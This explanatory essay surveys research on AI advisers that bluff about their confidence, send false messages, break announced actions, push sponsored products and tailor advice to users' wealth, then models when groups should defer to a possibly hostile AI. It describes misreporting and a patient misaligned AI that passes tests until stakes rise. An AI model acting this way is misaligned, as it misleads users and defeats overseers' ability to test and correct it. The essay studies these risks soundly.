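Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, study an agent that earns a fee whenever a user gives it a task, whether or not it succeeds. The user has two tasks in sequence, and finishing each is worth 1 to her. She can do a task herself at a cost of 0.50 and always succeed, or pay the agent 0.10 to try. The agent succeeds with probability 0.85 on an easy task and 0.15 on a hard one. The agent knows which kind each task is, but the user sees only its report of high or low confidence.

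Delegating an easy task is worth 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75 to her on average, and delegating a hard one is worth 0.05. Doing the work herself is worth 0.50, so she wants to delegate only easy tasks. She does not know whether the agent is honest or strategic, or whether it is able (80% of tasks are easy for it) or less able (20% are). If she does the work herself, she does not learn whether the agent would have succeeded.

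Honest reporting is not an equilibrium. Suppose she expects even strategic agents to be honest. She then delegates after every report of high confidence and blames any failure on bad luck, since even easy tasks fail 15% of the time. An agent with a hard task can therefore claim high confidence, collect the fee and fail without looking dishonest. The claim also makes the agent look more able, because able agents have easy tasks more often.

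Concern for its reputation can reduce the agent's lying but not eliminate it. If the agent cares mainly about the second fee and could lose the user's trust after one failure, it bluffs on only some of its hard tasks. It cannot stop bluffing altogether, because the user would then forgive every failure and bluffing would again carry no penalty. In the second round, the agent no longer has a reason to protect its reputation, so a strategic agent always claims high confidence if the user will act on that claim.

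Arghal and colleagues had one language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, play the agent. They told it that it was "strategic", gave it its true chance of success, and instructed it to maximise its total payoff. It claimed high confidence on 98% of easy tasks and on 56% of hard ones, which it had been told it would probably fail. Where the theory predicts that it will always bluff, it did so 72% of the time, apparently because it underestimated how readily the user would delegate. Four other wordings of the prompt produced more bluffing, up to 86% of hard tasks.

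Bluffs are expensive for the user, because delegating a hard task costs her 0.45 while delegating an easy one gains her only 0.25. Consider a single round with a user who believes every report. If the agent is able and behaves as the model did, her average gain from having it is

0.8 × 0.983 × 0.25 − 0.2 × 0.56 × 0.45 = 0.146,

compared with 0.20 if it were honest. If the agent is less able, the same formula with 0.2 and 0.8 exchanged gives −0.15, so she would be better off without it.

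Arghal and colleagues calculate that, across both rounds and all the beliefs they tested, the model's behaviour eliminates 68% of what a trusting user would gain from an honest agent. A sceptical user who knew exactly how often the model bluffs could recover less than a third of that loss, because she cannot tell a bluff from a true report of high confidence and has to accept both or refuse both.

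### Why one distortion hid the truth and the other did not

The models exaggerated in both experiments. In the first, the advisers could report any number, so adding a constant still gave different states different reports. In the second, the agent had only two possible reports, so exaggerating made a hard task look exactly like an easy one. The user also did not know whether the agent was honest, so she could not know how much to discount its report.

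The rewards differed too. An expert in Crawford and Sobel's game wants an action slightly above the right one and would suffer from a large mistake. The agent in the Confidence Game earns the same fee for a failure as for a success, so only its reputation restrains it, and that restraint is weak when honest agents sometimes fail too. The prompt may also have contributed, since it told gpt-oss-120b that a strategic agent's report need not match the truth. Neither study varied these features one at a time, so it is unclear which mattered most.

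### False messages that nobody asked for

A model may also mislead when its prompt doesn't mention strategy or dishonesty. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) tested 18 models in simple games with two options. The model chose an option and sent the other player a message about its choice before that player chose. In the main game, one player's gain was the other's loss, so a false message could benefit the model.

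All 18 models misstated their choice in at least some conditions. Eleven did so more often in the main game than when all payoffs were zero, and eleven did so more often in the main game than when the other player had already moved and the message could not change anything. A reminder that lying is morally wrong significantly reduced false messages in eight models.

These comparisons suggest that many of the false messages were not random mistakes. But the evidence is weaker for some models. Only four lied more in the main game than in one where both players could do well together, and only four showed a clear response to the payoffs after a correction for the number of tests. Many of the models, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, are also several generations old.

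In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether nine newer models break their promises. In one of the six games, each of three players has five tokens and can put any number of them into a common pool. The pool grows by half, and the players share it equally. If everyone contributes five tokens, each ends up with 7.5. If one player promises five but contributes nothing while the others contribute five, that player ends up with 10 and the others with 5 each.

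Across all the games, the models broke from the action they had announced 56.6% of the time. The rate ranged from 29% for the smaller of two Qwen models to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash. Models broke their promises in 73% of cases where doing so would benefit them without hurting the group, but in only 38% of cases where they would gain at the group's expense.

Calling these broken promises is a stretch, because the researchers wrote the announcements and told each model that it had made them. The prompt also told the model to maximise its payout, so a model that contributed nothing was following instructions. When Shi and colleagues had another model rate the explanations, it found little or no recognition in most of them that the player was going back on its word.

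### Advice with a sponsor

A company can give a chatbot a similar stake by adding a sentence to its instructions. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as assistants on a flight-booking site. The instructions suggested, but did not require, that the models favour airlines that paid the site a commission. Each model had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost almost twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%.

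In another test, users asked to book a particular unsponsored flight, and many models brought up a sponsored alternative. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers, but on average the models did not mention the sponsorship 65% of the time. A check for factual accuracy would therefore have missed most of the distortion.

Most models recommended the sponsored flight less often when the site's instructions told them to consider only the customer's interests, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often, in many cases over 90% of the time. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments with 12 models and found that a short request from the user removed the preference for sponsored products in all 12, except when the products were likely to harm the user, as with predatory loans.

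A user will make such a request only if she suspects a bias. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether people notice one. They asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book to keep, using either a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. A fifth of the books, chosen at random, had a "sponsor".

| How participants chose a book | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
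|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranks sponsored books higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that lists sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The warning and labels did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence. People can learn from a label that an adviser is biased, but not how much to discount its advice. It is less clear that the chatbot harmed anyone, because people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot were about as willing as other participants to keep their book instead of taking a dollar. Their willingness fell by about five percentage points when they learned about the sponsorship.

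These experiments show what a company could do, which differs from what the largest companies say they do. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), companies mostly present advertisements in AI assistants as clearly labelled units. For example, ChatGPT may show some users labelled advertisements below its answers. Anthropic says that advertisers will not influence Claude's answers.

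Developers may also have subtler interests, such as keeping users engaged or promoting their own products. *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations* (2026) tests whether models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tend to recommend themselves over competitors. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that correcting a model's answers does not end a conflict of interest, because the developer still profits from engagement and controls how the model treats users.

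### Advice that depends on the user's wealth

An adviser can serve a user badly even if nobody has given it an interest in the outcome. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) reports 325,000 trials in which 13 models acted as personal assistants. The assistants could read an invented user's profile or emails, and recommended flights, health insurance or graduate programmes from a fixed list of 200 options. Rich and poor users made identical requests, such as a flight to Chicago for a meeting.

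Eight of the 13 models systematically recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. With full access to the user's profile, Claude Opus 4.8 recommended wealthy users flights that cost $198 more on average than those it recommended to poor users, and insurance that cost $284 more a month. GPT-5.5 had smaller gaps of $92 and $122. Hiding the user's finances from the assistant nearly closed the flight gap. Hiding only the user's job did not, and it widened GPT-5.5's insurance gap by 40%.

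Wealthy travellers may want more expensive flights, so the gap alone does not show bad advice. It is harder to defend when users ask for the cheapest option. Even when they did, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones. The difference was only about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8. A price limit in dollars brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models.

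### Error, learned bias or a goal?

An adviser may report something false because it is mistaken, because it has a learned bias that tilts its reports in one direction whether or not this serves a purpose, or because it is pursuing a goal that the false report advances. A user cannot tell these causes apart from a single false report, but they need different remedies. Better evidence reduces mistakes, and the user can subtract a steady bias once she has measured it. But an adviser that pursues a goal may respond to her correction by exaggerating more, as Crawford and Sobel's expert does.

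Arghal and colleagues partly separated these causes by giving gpt-oss-120b real mathematics questions without telling it how likely it was to be right. When they simply asked for its confidence, it averaged 82%, while 73% of its answers were right. Overconfidence brought no reward here, so this gap looks like error or habit. When they asked within the game, the gap grew from about 10 percentage points to 19. Its confidence also became less informative, as the difference in average confidence between right and wrong answers fell from 29 points to 14. The incentive probably caused much of this change, although the longer prompt may also have made the answers worse.

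Flattery is probably a learned bias. Developers train models partly on people's ratings, and people may give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. Arghal and colleagues cite research that links this kind of training to flattery and manipulation. A model can learn to flatter without having any goal beyond the conversation.

The effect of wealth also looks more like a learned bias than a goal. The assistants earned nothing from expensive tickets, and may have learned from their training data that rich people buy them. Priyanshu and colleagues state that they do not assume the assistants have intentions.

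The sponsored recommendations are harder to classify. If the models were trying to earn money for the booking site, they should have recommended sponsored flights more often when the commission was higher. Wu and colleagues varied the commission from 1% to 20% of the price and found no consistent response, although most models did take account of what the price meant for the user. The models therefore seem to have been following a suggestion more than maximising revenue. However, some recommended sponsored flights so often that there was little room for an increase.

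The best evidence that AI advisers distort reports in pursuit of a goal is that some distort more when it is more useful. Many models in Taylor and Bergen's study sent fewer false messages when a lie could no longer affect the other player. In the Confidence Game, gpt-oss-120b bluffed more when the immediate fee mattered more. It also stated the payoff it expected from each report and, when these payoffs differed, chose the report with the higher one 95% of the time.

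In the Confidence Game, though, the goal came from the prompt. Taylor and Bergen likewise do not conclude that models scheme in pursuit of their own goals. An assigned payoff resembles a goal in that the model selects reports that raise it, so the results are relevant to any adviser whose operator has a stake in the decision. But the payoff lasts only as long as the prompt, and the model may treat it as part of a role in a game.

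A goal that a model acquired in training could persist across conversations, and its users and developers might not know about it. To find such a goal, researchers would need to look for reports that favour the same outcome in many unrelated tasks without any instruction to do so. They would also need to check whether the distortion disappears when it can no longer affect that outcome. The experiments on wealth gave no such instruction, but they did not include this check.

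## Should a group defer to the most capable decider when its goals are uncertain?

The argument for deferring to the most capable decider is that it is right more often than anyone else, so a group that wants to be right should do what it recommends. Log-odds weighting seems to support this, since it gives an AI system that is right 99% of the time more weight than the combined weight of five people who are each right 70% of the time.

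The argument also requires that the decider's choices serve the group. An accurate decider with other goals will use its accuracy to pursue them. The group may not have a single shared interest, either. LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that the useful question is whether an AI system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs. A system can perform almost perfectly and still favour some people to the detriment of others. The calculations that follow assume the easier case, in which the group agrees on its goal.

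### How much doubt cancels an expert's advantage

Suppose a member has competence p but is hostile with probability q, in which case she always votes for the wrong option. Her vote is then right with probability

(1 − q)p.

For a single decision, the log-odds formula should use this effective competence. An expert with a competence of 0.9 and a 10% chance of being hostile has an effective competence of 0.81, so her weight falls from 2.20 to 1.45.

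In the earlier group of two experts and three weaker members, suppose that one expert may be hostile and everyone else is certainly honest. The original weights are right 92.7% of the time if she is honest and 58.3% if she is hostile, so overall they are right with probability

0.927 − 0.343q.

If the group ignores her and follows the other expert, it is right 90% of the time. This is more accurate than using the original weights once q passes about 8%.

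| Chance that the expert is hostile | Original weights | Follow the other expert alone | Weights based on effective competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.7% | 90.0% | 92.7% |
| 5% | 90.9% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| 10% | 89.2% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| 20% | 85.8% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

The last column shows what the group could achieve if it knew q. When q is between about 5% and 19%, the group's best rule is to follow the trusted expert unless the suspect expert and all three weaker members vote the other way. Above 19%, it should follow the trusted expert however the others vote, until q is so high that a vote from the suspect expert is good evidence for the opposite option.

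The same reasoning applies to a group that is considering whether to hand over a decision completely. If the group would be right with probability h on its own, it should defer only if (1 − q)p is greater than h, or

q < 1 − h/p.

If the group is right 90% of the time and an AI system 99%, the group should defer only if q is below 9.1%. A perfect AI system would raise this limit only to 10%, so further gains in accuracy do little to justify deference. A less competent group should accept more risk. If it is right only 60% of the time, the limit is 39%.

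These limits assume that all mistakes are equally costly. But a hostile decider can choose which mistakes to make, and would presumably choose expensive ones. If a deliberate mistake costs k times as much as an ordinary one, the condition becomes

q < (p − h) / (k − (1 − p)).

With the same AI system and a group that is right 90% of the time, the limit falls to 0.9% when k is 10 and to 0.09% when k is 100.

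### Why a good record may not lower the risk

The obvious way to reduce q is to watch how the expert behaves. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a person deciding whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. Only actions can show reliability, so experts become credible by repeatedly providing accurate and valuable information. This can sustain long relationships without binding contracts, but an expert may eventually benefit from exploiting his reputation.

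Suppose an expert will advise a group on nine decisions with a stake of 1 and then on one with a stake of 20. A hostile expert gains the stake when the group decides wrongly and loses it when the group decides correctly. The group stops listening after the first piece of bad advice. If he misleads the group immediately, he gains 1. If he gives good advice on the first nine decisions, his record matches an honest expert's, and he can then mislead the group on the last one for a total gain of 20 − 9 = 11.

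If the last stake were below 10, the expert would do better to mislead the group at once, and the group would discover his hostility before losing much. A group can therefore protect itself to some extent by keeping the largest stake small compared with the help an expert has to give first. This is hard if nobody knows in advance which decision will matter most.

A long record still rules out some hostile experts. Suppose 10% of experts are hostile, and half of those are patient enough to behave well until the stakes are high. Once a long record has exposed the impatient half, the chance that an expert with a good record is hostile is 5.3%. More good behaviour on small decisions will not reduce that chance further.

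*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about safety tests. If a misaligned AI misbehaved at random on 1% of tasks, it would pass 1,000 tests less than once in 20,000 attempts, so a clean record would be excellent evidence against such misbehaviour. But an AI that recognises tests could pass all of them and misbehave later. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars did something similar without any reasoning, by detecting emissions tests and switching to a cleaner mode.

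One response is to make tests and real tasks look the same. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) describes a 2024 study of this idea by Eric Chen and colleagues. If the AI cannot tell tests from real tasks or remember earlier ones, and the decision maker runs enough tests, a misaligned AI either reveals its misalignment or behaves well to avoid detection. Keeping the AI from noticing the difference is difficult. Kovařík and colleagues report that models have already recognised some tests, and expect them to get better at it.

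### Honest advisers who hide good advice

Suspicion can also spoil the advice of an expert whose goals are exactly the same as the decision maker's. In Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001), the decision maker thinks such an adviser may be biased in favour of one option. Recommending that option makes him look more biased, so he has a reason to recommend the other one even when he knows it is worse.

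For example, suppose half of all projects are good and the adviser knows which. There is a 20% chance that he is biased and recommends every project. If honest advisers tell the truth, a third of all recommendations to approve come from biased advisers, while recommendations to reject never do. An honest adviser who sees a good project can therefore recommend it, which helps the decision maker today but lowers trust in him, or recommend rejecting it, which shows that he is not biased.

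Morris shows that if the adviser cares enough about his reputation, he conveys no information in equilibrium. The result also holds in a repeated version of the model, where the adviser cares about his reputation only because he wants the decision maker to listen to his good advice later.

The committee members in Visser and Swank's model want to look competent, whereas Morris's adviser wants to look aligned. An AI adviser could also face pressure to look aligned. Suppose developers treated any recommendation to give AI systems more authority as a sign of misalignment. An aligned system that expected to lose influence by making such a recommendation would have a reason to withhold it, even if following it would save lives. The decision maker could then err by trusting a hostile adviser with a good record or by taking an honest adviser's caution at face value.

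### Limiting how many cases an AI can influence

A decision maker who cannot find out whether an AI is aligned can still limit the harm it could do. Fudenberg and Liang study a decision maker who chooses what patient information an AI can access before it advises on treatment.

In the main example, 40% of patients need a risky treatment. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and treating nobody is worth 0. With no further information, a hospital should treat nobody. Suppose the hospital lets the AI see which patients have an attribute that 40% of them share. The hospital doesn't know how the attribute is related to the need for treatment. The AI reports what share of patients need treatment among those with the attribute and among those without it, and the hospital treats each group in which the reported share is at least one half.

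In the best case, the patients with the attribute are exactly those who need treatment, and the AI's output identifies them correctly. The hospital treats the right 40% of patients and gains 0.4 per patient on average.

In the worst case, the attribute is just as informative, but the AI lies. It reports that nobody with the attribute needs treatment and that two thirds of the other patients do. Since two thirds of 60% is 40%, the report is consistent with everything the hospital already knows. The hospital then treats the 60% of patients without the attribute, none of whom need it, and loses 0.6.

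The hospital can reduce this risk by giving the AI a rarer attribute. If just under 20% of patients have it, the AI can mislead the hospital only about those patients. It cannot get the other patients treated, because even if they included everyone who needs treatment, slightly less than half of them would need it.

| Share of patients with the attribute | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| No attribute | 0 | 0 |
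| Just under 20% | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| 40% | +0.4 | −0.6 |

If the hospital expects the best case from an aligned AI and the worst case from a misaligned one, it should provide the common attribute when the chance of misalignment is below one third, the rare attribute when it is between one third and one half, and nothing when it is above one half.

The trade-off is simpler when fewer than a third of patients need the treatment. If 30% need it and the hospital is willing to risk treating 10% wrongly, it should choose attributes that single out at most 10% of patients. An aligned AI can then help at most 10% of patients, and a misaligned one can harm no more than that. This method limits how many decisions can go wrong, unlike a ceiling on an expert's choices, which limits the size of each error.

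A hospital should therefore use an AI that has a 30% chance of being misaligned, whereas the group of five should abandon its original weights when the chance of misalignment is 8%. The hospital should use the AI because it has no better adviser and a wrong treatment does only as much harm as a right one does good. In the simpler case, if a wrong treatment did nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the hospital should stop using the AI once the chance of misalignment exceeded 10%.

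The method also needs reliable data on how common each attribute is and how many patients need treatment overall, because these data limit the AI's lies. It works only if the AI has no influence beyond its report, so it would not restrain an AI agent that could act on its own.

### Some decisions or all of them

Herrmann and colleagues ask when a decision maker should delegate to an expert whose goals and beliefs are both uncertain. In one example, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, all equally likely, or leave it closed and get nothing. She would gain 2 on average by opening it. Bob could decide for her after learning one amount that is not in the box.

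If Bob shared Alice's goals, he would leave the box closed if he learned that it did not contain 8, and open it otherwise. She would then gain 2.33 on average. But suppose that opening the box is worth either 4 more or 3 less to him than to her, with equal probability. In the first case he always opens it, so his knowledge makes no difference. In the second he opens it only if he knows that it does not contain −5. Alice would gain 1.92 on average by delegating, so she should decide for herself.

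A smaller difference in goals would do no harm here. If opening the box were worth 0.9 more to Bob than to Alice, he would still make the choice she wants every time, so she should delegate. But she should not let him decide about every box. If he knew that another box would lose her 0.5 on average, he would still open it, because he would gain 0.4.

Herrmann and colleagues prove that if a decision maker is willing to delegate every possible decision to an expert, then once she knows what he believes and wants, she must agree with his preferences between options. If they disagreed about even one pair of options, she would do better to make that choice herself. Delegating everything therefore requires near-perfect alignment. She must also be willing to adopt the expert's expectations as her own, so shared goals are not enough. When she delegates only certain kinds of decision, only disagreements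 that could affect those decisions matter.

A third factor, besides goals and accuracy, is reach, meaning the options and problems a decider has access to. In another example, Alice has access to three boxes, which are worth 2, 0 and −1.67 on average. She leaves the last one closed, so she gains an average of 0.67 per box. Bob has the same goals and beliefs but also has access to two better boxes, so he gains an average of 1.9 per box. Alice would gain from delegating to him even if he charged her 1 per box.

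An expert with enough reach could be useful to Alice even if he were hostile, provided his worst option was better for her than her own best option. But reach can also make delegation more dangerous, because an AI system might be able to manipulate people in ways that a human decider could not, or enter high-stakes automated negotiations that a human would never face. In the earlier formula, such options raise k, the harm done by a deliberate mistake.

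A decision maker who faces the same kind of problem many times can try both methods and see which works better. Herrmann and colleagues find that this works in preliminary simulations, but warn that it becomes less useful as the stakes rise. Trials on small decisions could also mislead, because the hostile expert in Sobel's model behaves well on them.

### What refusing a better decider costs

In late November 2026, executives of the leading AI companies argued publicly about whether people should give decisions to AI. In the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported that many people inside Anthropic think humanity should hand some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. On this view, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical once AI is demonstrably better than any person at curing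 diseases or preventing disasters. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars. If statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers, they argue, people should drive much less, or not at all.

Refusing to defer to the most capable decider could do great harm. If doctors choose the right treatment for 90% of 100,000 patients a year and an AI system would do so for 99%, keeping the decision with the doctors means 9,000 more patients get the wrong treatment each year. A hospital accepts these additional errors for as long as it waits to be certain of the AI's goals.

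Human deciders may be misaligned too, and a fair comparison with an AI has to include that risk. If there is a 5% chance that the people who would otherwise decide are corrupt and always choose wrongly, their effective competence falls from 0.9 to 0.855. The highest acceptable risk that the AI is hostile then rises from 9% to 14%.

The comparison with cars is persuasive for decisions that resemble driving, where crashes are visible, there are many journeys to learn from, and a single bad decision usually harms few people. Statistics are less useful when nobody can tell what would have happened under another decision, as is often true of economic policy. They also measure only how a system has behaved so far, which, as Sobel's theory shows, may reveal little about a decider that is waiting for a bigger opportunity.

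### Can the group change its mind?

How much risk a group should accept depends heavily on whether it can take its decisions back. Suppose again that people are right 90% of the time, and that an AI system is right 99% of the time if it is honest and never if it is hostile. In each of 50 years, an honest AI adds 9 percentage points of accuracy, and a hostile one takes away 90.

If deferring is irreversible, it is worthwhile only if the chance that the AI is hostile is below 9%. If the group would notice a hostile AI after one year and take back control, it would risk 90 points to gain 450, so deferring would be worthwhile if that chance were below 83%. But a patient hostile AI would behave well for as long as the group could still remove it.

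Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose the ability to change course even if no AI system tries to seize power. They think economies, states and cultures have served human interests largely because they need people to take part. As AI takes over more of the work, this need disappears. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits, for example, depends less on its citizens. Companies and governments that keep people involved may also lose out to competitors that don't.

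If this is right, a group can make a series of handovers that each look sensible and still end up worse off. Judging each handover only by whether the AI decides better ignores the group's shrinking ability to reverse the others. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that technological change may seem to have usually made people better off, but they argue that this depended on people being needed. Their argument describes how people could gradually lose control, but doesn't measure how likely that is.

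### What the two sides said

The companies' public statements differed less than the dispute suggests. According to Mills, Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, Newsweek, 2026) reports that Altman also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

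Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, criticised what he called a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will replace humans as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Someone who expects a handover may therefore still oppose it.

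Mills also listed earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In a February interview, Amodei said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

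Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports his view that gains in efficiency or security can never justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Axios told Newsweek that it stood by its report.

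All of these executives sell AI systems and risk little by stating a principle, so their words have some of the weaknesses of cheap talk, but their arguments still deserve an answer. Amodei opposes letting AI govern but accepts letting it complete particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Herrmann and colleagues draw a similar distinction between delegating every decision and delegating some kinds. A government has to deal with whatever problems arise, so letting AI govern comes close to delegating every decision.

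His appeal to legitimacy is a separate argument, because it would apply even if q were zero. Castro reports that he compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, in which faster decisions would not justify giving up self-determination. The formulas above measure only whether decisions are right. People who also value making their own decisions should count that value in favor of keeping control, and they may disagree about how large it is.

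The line between tasks and government is least clear when the task is to build the next AI system. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Amodei accepts there may need to be limits on using AI too autonomously for this purpose. The reason Castro gives is that AI capabilities could then advance faster than people can control them or adapt. An AI that builds its successor completes a single task, but it also influences the goals and reach of the system that makes later decisions. Mistakes in that influence may be hard to notice in time to reverse them.
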